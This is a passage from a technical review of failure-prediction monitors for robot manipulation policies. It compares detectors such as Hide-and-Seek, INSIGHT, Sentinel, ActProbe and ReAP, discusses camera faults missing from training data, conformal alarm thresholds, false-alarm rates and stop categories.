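This trains the network to produce a peak but doesn't determine the scores around it. Park and colleagues therefore add another penalty after 50 rounds of training. They find the step at which the score in a failed run rises most sharply, treat it as the start of the failure, and penalize the network unless the average score from then on exceeds the earlier average by a set amount. Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The sharpest rise is at the fourth step, and the averages are 0.13 before it and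 0.75 from then on. If the required difference is 0.5, there is no penalty.

On average, the sharpest rise came 42% of the way through the run for OpenVLA and 47% for π0, close to the average for GPT-5.2's marks. Averages can agree even when the positions in individual runs don't, but training with GPT-5.2's marks instead of the sharpest rise gave similar overall accuracy.

The next table shows balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, with thresholds from conformal prediction.

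| Policy and setting | logpZO | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 55% | 78% | 83% |
| π0, simulation | 68% | 80% | 89% |
| π0.5, simulation | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 66% | 80% | 91% |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | 84% | 88% | 97% |

Each real-arm result comes from 40 rollouts on one held-out task, so the 97% is less certain than it looks. In the simulated tests with OpenVLA and π0, labeling every step of a failed run as failed lowered the accuracy of an otherwise identical detector by about 19 percentage points. The accuracy gap to SAFE-MLP is smaller, probably because SAFE-MLP's running total gives more weight to later steps, which are more likely to be bad.

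In the simulated failures that Hide-and-Seek detected, its alarms came an average of 2% to 8% of the run before GPT-5.2's mark, or 0.4 to 1.6 s in a 20 s run. The example arm brakes in 0.25 s, so the average alarm would leave enough time. But with such a small average lead, many individual alarms probably came too late. SAFE-MLP's average alarm came after the mark in three of four comparisons, once by 27% of the run.

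### What step labels add

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared the two kinds of label directly. Its monitor decides when a robot should ask a person for help. It uses π0-FAST, which gives each candidate action token a probability and then chooses one. For each chosen token, the monitor calculates four measures of uncertainty, including the entropy of these probabilities. A small network then turns the pattern of these measures across all the tokens into a help score.

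Looking at the whole pattern appears to be important. Gu and colleagues tested simpler token measures, such as average entropy, on the same kind of policy, and the results on the real arm ranged from 0.46 to 0.59, close to guessing.

Karli and colleagues trained one version on step labels. An expert looked at each image and the action that the policy chose, and marked the step as needing help if the action did not advance the task. The other version learned only whether each episode (a complete rollout) succeeded. It combines the step scores ℓ<sub>t</sub> into an episode score with a formula that strongly favors the highest:

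episode score = (1/6) log Σ exp(6ℓ<sub>t</sub>)

For step scores of 0, 0 and 2, the result is almost exactly 2, so one bad step is enough to mark an episode as failed, much as in Hide-and-Seek.

Karli and colleagues recorded a real xArm7 robot arm performing four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. They collected 160 rollouts in familiar layouts and 469 with moved, turned or new objects.

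| Result | Trained on step labels | Trained on episode labels |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needing help that it found, familiar layouts | 78% | 19% |
| Steps needing help that it found, changed layouts | 43% | 10% |
| Failed episodes that it found, familiar layouts | 96% | 73% |
| Failed episodes that it found, changed layouts | 91% | 59% |
| Flagged episodes that really failed, familiar layouts | 64% | 85% |
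| Flagged episodes that really failed, changed layouts | 75% | 85% |

The version with episode labels recognized most failed episodes but rarely identified the steps where the robot needed help. In a separate analysis of timing, it first asked for help at step 7.9 of a failed episode on average, while the version with step labels first asked at step 5.6. But it interrupted successful episodes less, making 0.12 requests per episode instead of 0.71.

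Step labels suit an emergency stop better because they lead to earlier alarms. They may also be easy to collect for camera faults, because an engineer who covers the lens or freezes the video during a recording knows exactly when the fault began. Someone still has to judge when the fault became dangerous, since many policies carry on safely through mild blur. Karli and colleagues ask whether an action advances the task, which would be the wrong question here because an arm can make progress while moving toward someone's hand.

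### Sentinel: checking whether successive plans agree

Some monitors use only the actions a policy outputs, so they need no access to its internals. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach in a monitor called Sentinel, which includes the STAC score.

Suppose a policy plans 16 actions and the robot executes eight before the policy plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. A large difference between these two sets of actions suggests that the policy's plans are unstable.

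Comparing one old plan with one new plan can be misleading. If an obstacle can be passed on either side, the policy might produce a plan that goes left in one sample and right in the next, even though nothing is wrong. STAC therefore samples many plans each time and measures the difference between the old and new groups. If half the plans go left and half go right both times, the difference is small.

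STAC adds up these differences over the run, so slight but constant jitter eventually triggers an alarm. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Unlike the predictors above, STAC needs no failed runs.

In one simulated task, two robots closed a box. When the box had an unfamiliar size or shape, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41%. STAC flagged 99% of the failures with these boxes and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. Three embedding-based scores flagged every run, including the successes, because every box looked unfamiliar.

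STAC can't detect when a policy keeps following a bad plan. To catch these failures, Sentinel also uses a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model that answers questions about images, to judge whether the robot is making progress. The VLM receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit. In simulated tests that mainly produced this kind of failure, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures. Adding the VLM increased this to 93% but raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

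On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures, the VLM nine, and the combination all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. The combined alarm took 9.6 s on average. GPT-4o took 14 s on average to answer, so Agia and colleagues intended the VLM only for failures that are not urgent. Detection also depends on how capable the VLM is. In Park and colleagues' simulated tests, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek.

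STAC's usefulness also depends on the policy. When Gu and colleagues used it on the LIBERO-10 tasks with ten samples per call, it scored 0.83 to 0.85 for π0-FAST but only 0.47 to 0.48 for π0, which is no better than guessing.

### ActProbe: learning from two numbers

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the actions to two numbers and trains a network on them. Both numbers come from plans the policy already produces, so the monitor needs no extra samples.

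The *temporal consistency error* is the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of successive plans. If the old plan was to move 1, 1 and 1 cm in the next three steps and the new one is to move 1, 0.5 and 0 cm, the error is (0 + 0.25 + 1)/3, or about 0.42 cm². The *action chunk magnitude* is the square root of the sum of squared commands in the chunk. It is large when the policy makes big corrections, which often come before a failure.

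The network also receives the elapsed time and an embedding of the written task description. Like SAFE, it learns from rollouts in which each step is given the label of the whole run. It has only about 24,000 trainable parameters, so it has little capacity to memorize individual tasks.

Huang and colleagues tested how well the scores from the first quarter of each run separated failures from successes. The table shows their results for unseen simulated tasks, on the same scale as for SAFE. The plan disagreement column is for a version of STAC that compares only one plan with the next.

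| Policy and tasks | Plan disagreement alone | SAFE-MLP | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | – | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

ActProbe was the most accurate in all four settings, although for GR00T it barely improved on simple disagreement. The early scores could be inflated if failed runs last longer than successful ones, since a quarter of a longer run covers more time. Even so, two numbers from the actions gave better early warnings on unseen tasks than thousands of numbers from inside the policy. Huang and colleagues suggest that the internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behavior, so a small network learns what its training tasks look like.

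### Whether a blinded policy looks abnormal

The experiments on degraded cameras suggest that a robot that has lost its view may still move smoothly, which could leave a monitor of its actions with little to detect. Neither Sentinel's tests nor ActProbe's simulated comparisons included a camera fault.

When a smear first appears on the lens, STAC compares a plan made from a clean image with one made from a smeared image. Lee and colleagues found that such plans can differ considerably, so the consistency error would probably jump once. Later plans all come from smeared images, so they may agree with each other again even if they are all wrong. A single jump might not push STAC's total over its threshold, and a smear that develops slowly may cause no jump at all.

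A black image could be even harder for ActProbe to detect. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, blacking out the scene camera made π0.5's movement commands smaller. ActProbe's designers associate failure with unusually large commands, so smaller ones might look like careful work. But the gripper also opened and closed more often than normal, which could raise the consistency error.

When the wrist camera's image froze, the commands looked almost normal at first, so ActProbe would probably raise no alarm then. When the scene camera's image froze, large commands often pushed the arm past its speed limits, and ActProbe might detect those commands.

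Sentinel's VLM might detect a frozen camera by accident, because frozen video looks like a stalled robot. But the answer would take many seconds, and if the robot has only one camera, the VLM receives the same frozen video as the policy. Consistent actions and a low entropy score in FIPER are therefore only weak evidence that the camera is working.

### Scoring a movement before the robot makes it

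ReAP estimates the risk of an action chunk before the robot executes it. Liu and colleagues train it in two stages.

The first detector judges the current image. It processes every camera view with DINOv2, compresses the result into a short list of numbers, and turns that list into a risk between 0 and 1. For a successful run, the target risk is 0 throughout. For a failed one, it rises in a straight line from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last, so a step a quarter of the way through has a target of about 0.25. This is a simpler solution to the labeling problem than Hide-and-Seek's, but it assumes that every failure develops steadily, so it still mislabels a run that goes well until a sudden slip.

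They then freeze the detector and train a predictor. The predictor takes the compressed image and the proposed actions, and estimates what the compressed image will be after the robot acts. In training, the program compares this estimate with the compressed version of the image that actually followed. The detector's final layer converts the estimate into a predicted risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its own threshold.

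The table shows results on the LIBERO-10 tasks. The alarm time is how far into a failed run the first alarm occurs, as a percentage of the run, averaged over all failed runs. Missed failures count as 100%.

| Monitor | OpenVLA, balanced accuracy | OpenVLA, alarm time | π0, balanced accuracy | π0, alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, both parts | 77.0% | 33% | 86.5% | 40% |
| ReAP, detector alone | 74.4% | 45% | 83.8% | 47% |
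| ReAP, predictor alone | 76.4% | 41% | 83.1% | 46% |
| SAFE-MLP | 68.7% | 64% | 86.9% | 38% |
| RND | 71.5% | 60% | 87.4% | 41% |
| FIPER | 80.8% | 81% | 86.6% | 52% |

With OpenVLA, ReAP gave by far the earliest warnings, though FIPER was more accurate. With π0, ReAP, SAFE-MLP and RND were almost equal in accuracy and timing. Adding the predictor to the detector made alarms earlier and more accurate with both policies. Earlier alarms are expected when either component can raise one, but the higher accuracy means the predictor wasn't just adding false alarms.

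Comparisons between papers are much less reliable than comparisons within one paper. On the same policy and task collection, SAFE-MLP had a balanced accuracy of 68.7% in Liu and colleagues' tests, but 82% on seen tasks and 78% on unseen ones in Park and colleagues' tests. The two groups averaged over different alarm thresholds, and their tests may have differed in other ways.

A score for proposed actions can also help the robot choose better ones. Park and colleagues had π0 propose several action chunks at a time and executed the one that Hide-and-Seek scored lowest. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%.

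ReAP predicts from a camera image, so a bad image can make its prediction wrong. If the image is frozen, the predictor estimates the effect of the next movement from a position the arm has already left. If grease hides a cup, the compressed image may not contain the cup, and the predicted risk of hitting it could stay low. ReAP's detector examines the image separately from the policy, so it could still learn to recognize the grease. But the detector's input comes from DINOv2, and in Keser and colleagues' tests, a familiarity score based on DINOv2 missed most foggy images.

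### Camera faults are missing from the training data

A failure predictor learns the kinds of failure in its recordings. The next table shows what those recordings contained in five of the studies.

| Study | Recorded runs | Changes to the normal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, real arm | 780, half of them failures | None |
| Hide-and-Seek, real arm | 320, including 120 failures | None, apart from varied starting positions |
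| INSIGHT, real arm | 629 | Moved, turned and new objects |
| Sentinel, calibration | 50 successes per simulated task, ten for the real task | Changed object sizes or positions, in testing only |
| ActProbe, simulation | 50 per task | None |

None of these recordings included degraded camera input. The failures in SAFE's examples were missed grasps, poor insertions, slipping objects and a policy that stopped moving. Park and colleagues deliberately used only failures caused by the policy's own mistakes, and they warn that features tied to the actions may not fully capture failures of perception. Liu and colleagues also train ReAP on ordinary successes and failures, without adding camera faults.

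Suppose a policy's features are two numbers, *x* and *y*. Slips and missed grasps raise *x*, while *y* hardly varies in the recordings. The network learns to raise an alarm when *x* is high, but nothing in the recordings trains it to respond to changes in *y*. If grease on the lens changes *y* but not *x*, the failure score stays low. With thousands of numbers instead of two, the score might rise by chance, but an engineer can't count on it.

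The obvious remedy is to record more runs with the lens smeared, the lights off or the video frozen. Lin and colleagues' vehicle monitor predicted far more of the safety violations after retraining on runs with missing lidar rays, which suggests that this can work.

The new recordings should include degraded runs in which the robot succeeded. If every blurred run in the data is a failure, the network can learn that blur means failure, and it then does the same job as the sharpness check with more computation. When the blurred runs include both successes and failures, the network can learn which tasks tolerate blur, which a sharpness check alone can't detect.

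The faults should also begin at different moments and vary in severity. If the engineer always covers the lens before the run starts, the network can't learn from the recordings what a change in the middle of a movement looks like.

### When the robot misses a person but completes the task

Even if the training data covered every camera fault, the labels would still be a problem. All the predictors described here that learn from failures define failure as not completing the task, but a robot can complete its task dangerously. For example, Suh and colleagues' real arm touched things it should not have in two of the runs it completed with the scene camera black. A predictor trained on task outcomes would learn to treat both runs as successes.

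Failing to detect a person is the most serious case. Suppose a mobile robot's object detector misses someone standing beside its path because of glare. The robot passes 10 cm from the person and delivers its load. The rollout counts as a success because the load arrived, so training lowers the rollout's failure score.

To predict such errors, the engineer has to label what the detector missed rather than how the task ended. A laser scanner or a second camera outside the glare can record where people were, and a program can mark each image in which the detector missed a person. A network trained on these labels estimates the probability of a missed person from the image or from the detector's internal features. The robot can slow down when that probability is high, even if the detector finds no one in the path.

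These labels are easier to collect than failed rollouts in one respect, because every image provides an example and nobody has to let the robot come close to a person. The recordings still need to include people who are in glare, in darkness or only partly visible. If the second sensor misses the same people as the camera, the labels will mark those images as safe.

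## Setting the alarm threshold between false alarms and missed hazards

Every detector described so far produces a score, and an engineer has to choose the score at which the robot stops. If this threshold is too low, the robot stops for harmless reflections, and if it is too high, the arm keeps reaching even when the camera lens is smeared.

### Errors per frame, per rollout and per hour

At ten frames per second, the monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces 36 separate false alarms an hour if none occur in consecutive frames.

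Most papers report the false alarm rate per rollout, meaning the share of successful rollouts with at least one false alarm. But operators notice the hourly rate, because they have to walk over, look for a fault and restart the robot after every stop. If a rollout lasts 20 s, a robot completes 180 an hour, so a rate of 5% per rollout means nine false alarms an hour. To have only one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the monitor can wrongly stop only one successful rollout in 1,440, or 0.07%.

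Converting a rate per frame into a rate per rollout is harder because false alarms come in clusters. A reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. If errors in different frames were independent, a rate of 0.1% per frame would affect 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> = 18% of 200-frame rollouts. But the 36 bad frames in an hour might all come from one reflection that lasts 3.6 s and stops the robot once. Engineers should therefore count separate stops in recorded work instead of calculating them from the rate per frame.

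### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose one rollout in 200 has a camera fault, and the monitor catches 95% of the faults but also stops 5% of the good rollouts. In 20,000 rollouts, it catches 95 of the 100 faults and stops 995 of the 19,900 good rollouts. Only 95 of its 1,090 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, write this calculation as

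share of alarms that are correct = *πD*/(*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of rollouts with a fault, *D* is the share of faults caught and *F* is the share of good rollouts stopped. Catching every fault would raise the result only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 49%.

The same formula shows why test results can look much better than daily use. For VLA-TuG, a failure predictor that uses a policy's internal numbers, Podolinsky and colleagues calculated minimums of 58% to 71% for the share of alarms that would be correct, with false-alarm limits of 10% or more. Those figures are possible only if at least 12% of rollouts fail. If one rollout in 200 failed and the false-alarm rate was 10%, no more than 5% of alarms could be correct, even if the predictor caught every failure.

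In the example with 1,090 alarms, an operator who always presses "continue" without looking is right 91% of the time. Operators therefore learn to stop checking, and then to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. Hospital staff call this problem *alarm fatigue*. When most bedside alarms need no action, people respond to them more slowly or silence them. Developers of robot failure detectors have mostly scored alarms against recorded rollouts, without observing operators, so their results don't show how many false alarms a robot operator will tolerate.

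### Deriving a threshold from successful rollouts

Conformal prediction turns a chosen limit on false alarms per rollout, *α*, into a threshold. The engineer records *n* successful rollouts and notes the highest score in each. Frames from the same rollout are not independent, so the method uses one score per rollout and treats a thousand frames from ten rollouts as ten pieces of evidence.

A new successful rollout will also have a highest score. If it takes place under the same conditions as the others, it is equally likely to take any place when all *n* + 1 scores are ranked from lowest to highest. Suppose the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the recorded scores. The new rollout then causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top *n* + 1 − *k* places, which has a probability of

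(*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1)

For this to be no more than *α*, *k* must be at least (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*). The threshold is therefore the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 rollouts and a 5% limit on false alarms, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. The probability of a false alarm is then 2/51, or 3.9%. With 19 rollouts, 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score. With 18 rollouts, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores, so no finite threshold can guarantee the 5% limit. A 1% limit needs at least 99 rollouts.

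Leaving out the "+ 1" can matter when there are few rollouts. With 20 rollouts, the plain 95th percentile is the 19th-lowest score, which gives a false-alarm probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected formula gives the 20th score and a probability of 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a monitor that tracks objects in the scene, uses the plain percentile and treats its limit as approximate. Agia had only ten successful rollouts for the chair-pushing threshold, and even a threshold at the highest of ten scores only keeps the false-alarm probability to 1/11, or 9.1%.

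### Thresholds that change during the task

A score may normally be low while the arm reaches and high while it grasps. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp, so it may miss a fault during the reach.

*Foresight* (2026) calculates a threshold for each moment *t* of the task:

threshold<sub>t</sub> = *μ*<sub>t</sub> + *q* *σ*<sub>t</sub>

Here *μ*<sub>t</sub> is the average score at time *t* in successful rollouts, and *σ*<sub>t</sub> measures how much the scores vary. The program finds the largest value of (score − *μ*<sub>t</sub>)/*σ*<sub>t</sub> in each rollout, then sets *q* so that this value exceeds *q* in only a share *α* of the rollouts.

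Suppose the score averages 2 with a spread of 0.5 during the reach, and 6 with a spread of 1 during the grasp. If *q* is 3, the thresholds are 3.5 for the reach and 9 for the grasp. A score of 5 during the reach triggers an alarm, but would not trigger one under a constant threshold of 9.

The proof requires separate rollouts for the average and for *q*, so splitting 50 rollouts in half leaves only 25 for *q*. *Foresight* uses the same rollouts for both, which makes its limit approximate. The method also assumes that successful runs follow a similar schedule. If the robot starts its grasp two seconds late, the monitor compares the grasp with the wrong part of the earlier runs.

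A simpler method sets a separate percentile threshold at each moment, but it has no proven limit on the false-alarm rate over a whole rollout. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent moments, about 64% of good rollouts would have at least one.

It isn't clear in advance whether a constant or a changing threshold works better. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, compared the two on a detector that checks whether recent images fit the robot's commands. With the wrist camera, the constant threshold caught 95.6% of failures with 2.5% false alarms, while the changing one caught 87.5% with no false alarms. With the fixed camera, the changing threshold caught slightly more failures (50.6% instead of 46.2%) but raised false alarms from 0% to 5%.

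### What the guarantee leaves out

The conformal limit applies only to false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets it perfectly.

Huang, Cai and colleagues show how much detectors with the same guarantee can differ. They set the thresholds of nearly all their detectors from the same 19 successful rollouts per task, with a limit of 5%. With the wrist camera, their own detector, logpZO and RND each raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful test rollouts. But they caught 95.6%, 61.9% and 42.2% of the failures, respectively. When the video froze during a real task that involved inserting a tube, their detector caught nine of ten failures, logpZO caught one and RND caught none. (Their detector took 1.7 s on average to react to the freezes it caught, and they note that a dedicated check may be enough for this fault.)

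The limit also holds only if new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changes in the environment or in operators' behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors can all break this assumption. When Römer and colleagues tested FIPER with the constant threshold, they set false-alarm limits of 1% to 10%, but it stopped 13% of successful rollouts. Most of the test rollouts had deliberately unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A camera monitor has the same problem whenever the lamps, lens or season changes.

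Even under identical conditions, the limit applies only to the average false-alarm rate over all the sets of rollouts that the engineer might have recorded, so a particular set can give a rate above it. With 19 rollouts and the highest score as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lower 95% of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or 38%. The chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 14%. Taking the highest score from 59 rollouts reduces the chance of exceeding 5% to just under 5%.

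Podolinsky and colleagues observed similar shortfalls in 14 experiments that divided the tasks differently. Thresholds based on the highest score in each rollout stayed within their false-alarm limits in only 57% to 71% of experiments for familiar tasks, depending on the limit, and in at most 21% for unseen tasks.

### Using failed rollouts to limit missed hazards

The conformal calculation can also limit the share of unsafe situations that produce no warning. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) do this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* by applying the calculation to examples of unsafe situations.

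For a camera monitor, the engineer can smear the lens during each of *n* recordings and note the highest score each one reaches while the robot still has time to stop. If the threshold is set just below the lowest of these scores, a new recording of the same kind has only a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of staying below it, so nineteen recordings are enough to limit misses to 5%. This guarantee doesn't cover frozen video, which needs its own recordings.

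*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe flights to set up a warning system for a simulated drone, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/26, or 3.8%. Adding safe flights to the calculation kept this guarantee and reduced false alarms.

The limit on false alarms sets a minimum threshold, and the limit on missed hazards sets a maximum. Suppose the successful rollouts give a minimum of 0.6. If the smeared rollouts give a maximum of 0.8, any threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 meets both limits. If they give a maximum of 0.4, no threshold meets both, and the engineer needs a better detector or looser limits.

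VLA-TuG can detect when no threshold meets both the false-alarm limit and the detection limit. It tests many candidate thresholds on recorded successes and failures, and keeps only those that meet both limits with 90% confidence. The detection limit counts only alarms raised no later than the start of the failure, so that moment has to be marked in each failed run. Podolinsky and colleagues had the AI model Gemini 3.5 Flash do this from video, for about one cent per run. In four to seven of the 14 experiments, depending on the limits, the method found no acceptable threshold. Where it did find one, both limits held on familiar tasks every time. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases and the detection limit in 57% to 90%.

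Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, build the limits into training. Their method penalizes a predictor for errors on recorded runs and for moving far from its starting point, which makes it more likely to have memorized the recordings. The sum of the two penalties gives an upper limit on errors in new environments that holds with a chosen probability for the particular set of recordings. This avoids the problem of an unlucky calibration set but needs far more data.

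Their drone had to predict a crash at least half a second ahead, because it took that long to stop. They trained the predictor in 20,000 simulated environments. For randomly placed obstacles, the proven upper limit on the rate of all errors was 12.8%, and the rate measured in simulation was 10.1%. In 30 real flights, including 15 with hidden obstacles, the predictor caught all 11 failures and raised three false alarms. Eleven failures are too few to establish a low miss rate, since a predictor that misses 20% of failures would still catch all 11 about one time in 12.

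*Task-driven detection* uses failures in yet another way. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, train a policy with a proven limit on its failure rate and then check whether new attempts break that limit. If *c* is the observed failure rate in *n* attempts and *b* is the limit, the probability of a result at least this bad under familiar conditions is at most

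exp(−2*n*(*c* − *b*)²) when *c* is greater than *b*

For an arm trained to lift mugs, the limit on the failure rate was 10%. Two failures in two attempts would give a p-value of exp(−2 × 2 × 0.9²) = 0.04, which is strong evidence that something has changed. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detector needed four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm to detect the change.

The detector ignores any change that doesn't affect performance, such as a new wall color. It also limits both kinds of error by returning "unknown" when the evidence is weak. But it can evaluate only completed attempts, so it can't stop a reach halfway. It would be suitable for detecting a lens that gets dirty over many attempts, alongside a faster monitor that checks each movement.

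### Weighing a miss against a false stop

A predictor that makes as few errors as possible may never raise an alarm. Farid, Snyder and colleagues give an example in which the robot sees one number *o* but not a second number *e*. Both are random values between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if their sum is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. Even when *o* has its highest value, failure is no more likely than success. Always predicting success therefore minimizes total errors, although it misses every failure.

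The engineer has to include the cost of each error. If *p* is the probability that carrying on will cause harm, the robot should stop when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false stop

or, equivalently, when *p* exceeds cost of a false stop/(cost of a miss + cost of a false stop). If a miss is nine times as costly as a false stop, the robot should stop when *p* is above 10%. In the example with two random numbers, this means stopping when *o* exceeds 0.2. The robot then misses only 4% of failures, but it also stops in 32% of the cases that would have ended well.

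A detector's score usually can't be used directly as *p*. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of good and faulty rollouts gives a well-calibrated score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one. If only one rollout in 200 is faulty in daily use, the odds fall to 9 × 1/199, so *p* is about 4%. The robot should still stop if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, because the threshold is then 1%.

False stops waste time and can also create hazards. An arm that halts suddenly can drop or swing its load, and a mobile robot can block an emergency exit or a vehicle's path. Every restart may also bring a person within reach of the machine. The consequences of a false stop vary during a task, so the best threshold may vary too. For example, stopping a robot on a ramp with a tall load may be dangerous, whereas an empty gripper can stop above a table with little consequence.

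### Persistence rules

A persistence rule filters out single odd frames but not lasting harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth.

Multiplying single-frame error rates greatly exaggerates the benefit of requiring several flagged frames in a row before an alarm. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of good frames at 30 frames per second. If these errors were independent, five in a row would occur about once in ten years of continuous operation. But suppose each error is followed by another 90% of the time, because the same reflection is still in view. The errors then come in runs that average ten frames, with about 108 runs an hour. Two-thirds of these runs last at least five frames, so a five-frame rule still allows 71 false alarms an hour. A 15-frame rule would allow 25, but would delay every alarm by another third of a second.

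The rule can also miss real faults. A loose cable that blanks two frames at a time never produces five bad frames in a row. If a check has an independent 90% chance of flagging a lasting smear in each frame, it flags all of the first five only 59% of the time, and the average wait for an alarm rises from five frames to about seven. Requiring only four of the last five frames to be flagged raises the chance of an alarm by the fifth frame to 92%.

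Applying the persistence rule before setting the conformal threshold can lower the threshold and catch more faults with the same limit on false alarms. For a five-frame rule, the engineer records the highest level that the score held for five consecutive frames in each rollout. If a successful run spikes to 9 once but never stays above 4 for five frames, the engineer records 4 instead of 9.

Adding scores over time is another way to ignore brief spikes. Römer and colleagues compared FIPER's sliding window with a running total over the whole run. The running total could be more accurate, but its alarms came much later. Failed runs last longer than successful ones, so their totals eventually cross the threshold simply because more time has passed.

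### Separate thresholds for slowing and stopping

A false slowdown does less harm than a false stop, so the robot can slow down on weaker evidence than it needs to stop. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, a false stop 10 and a false slowdown 1, and slowing down prevents half the harm of a miss. The robot should then slow down when *p* is between 0.2% and 1.8%, and stop when *p* is higher.

Conformal prediction can set the slowdown and stop thresholds from the same recordings. With 50 successful rollouts, a 20% false-alarm limit puts the slowdown threshold at the 41st smallest score, and a 5% limit puts the stop threshold at the 49th. The lower threshold produces more false alarms but responds earlier and catches more faults, while the higher one keeps full stops rare. If a score hovers around the lower threshold, the robot may repeatedly slow down and speed up. To prevent this, the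 engineer can require the score to fall well below that threshold before the robot returns to full speed.

### Combining detectors

When a robot has two detectors, the engineer can have it stop when either one raises an alarm or only when both do. Suppose each detector misses 20% of faults and wrongly stops 5% of good rollouts. If their errors are independent, stopping on either alarm misses 4% of faults and wrongly stops 9.75% of good rollouts, while requiring both alarms misses 36% and wrongly stops 0.25%. Stopping on either alarm is also faster, because the robot doesn't have to wait for the slower detector.

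Errors are rarely independent, because detectors often use the same image. If a dark image hides the same fault from both detectors, the "either" rule catches no more than one detector would. The table shows measured results from three studies.

| Detectors | Rule | Failures caught | Good rollouts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cameras (Huang, Cai and colleagues) | Wrist camera alone | 95.6% | 2.5% |
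| | Either | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| | Both | 45.6% | 0% |
| Unfamiliarity and entropy, constant thresholds (Römer and colleagues) | Either | 93% | 57% |
| | Both | 59% | 13% |
| STAC and a vision-language model, box closing (Agia) | STAC alone | 99% | 6% |
| | Either | 100% | 13% |

Adding the fixed camera hardly helped, because the wrist camera already caught nearly everything the fixed camera did. Requiring both cameras to agree was much worse, since the weaker one could block a correct alarm. In Römer and colleagues' tests, alarms came on average 20% of the way through the maximum task time when either camera could trigger them, compared with 45% when both had to agree.

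For box closing, combining STAC with the vision-language model caught 1% more failures than STAC alone but more than doubled the false alarms. The combination was far more useful when robots kept following a bad plan, a failure STAC often missed. A second detector is therefore most useful for faults the first one can't detect.

Camera checks for different faults need a rule that raises the alarm if either check triggers, because a frozen image may trigger only the freeze check. A rule that requires both to trigger is better suited to two noisy measurements of the same fault, such as two blur scores.

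If the robot stops when any detector raises an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates, even if the detectors' errors are related. An engineer who wants a total limit of 5% for three detectors can give each a limit of 1.67%, which requires at least 59 successful rollouts for calibration.

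## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot's response is safer than carrying on. Stopping in place works for most arms bolted to a table, but a drone would drift and a walking robot could fall. The engineer has to choose a response before the camera fails, for each robot and often for each stage of its task.

| Response | What it depends on | What can go wrong |
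|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Clear space ahead in the last good image | People keep approaching at the same speed |
| Hold position with power on | Working motors and joint sensors | The motors overheat, or the arm keeps pressing on someone |
| Stop under control, then cut power | Motors that work until standstill, brakes that hold the load | The gripper may let go when it loses power |
| Cut power at once | Brakes that engage without power | The arm leaves its path, and a drone falls |
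| Retreat along a known path | Joint sensors, a path that is still clear | Someone has stepped into the path |
| Switch to another sensor | A sensor that the fault has not affected | The policy may work badly without the first camera |
| Repair the image | Damage that leaves enough information | The repaired image may be convincing but wrong |
| Ask a person | A safe way to wait, a usable view | The person may respond slowly or misjudge the scene |

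Many robots need several of these responses in sequence. A robot arm might slow down at the first weak alarm, stop at a stronger one, and call a person once it is still.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

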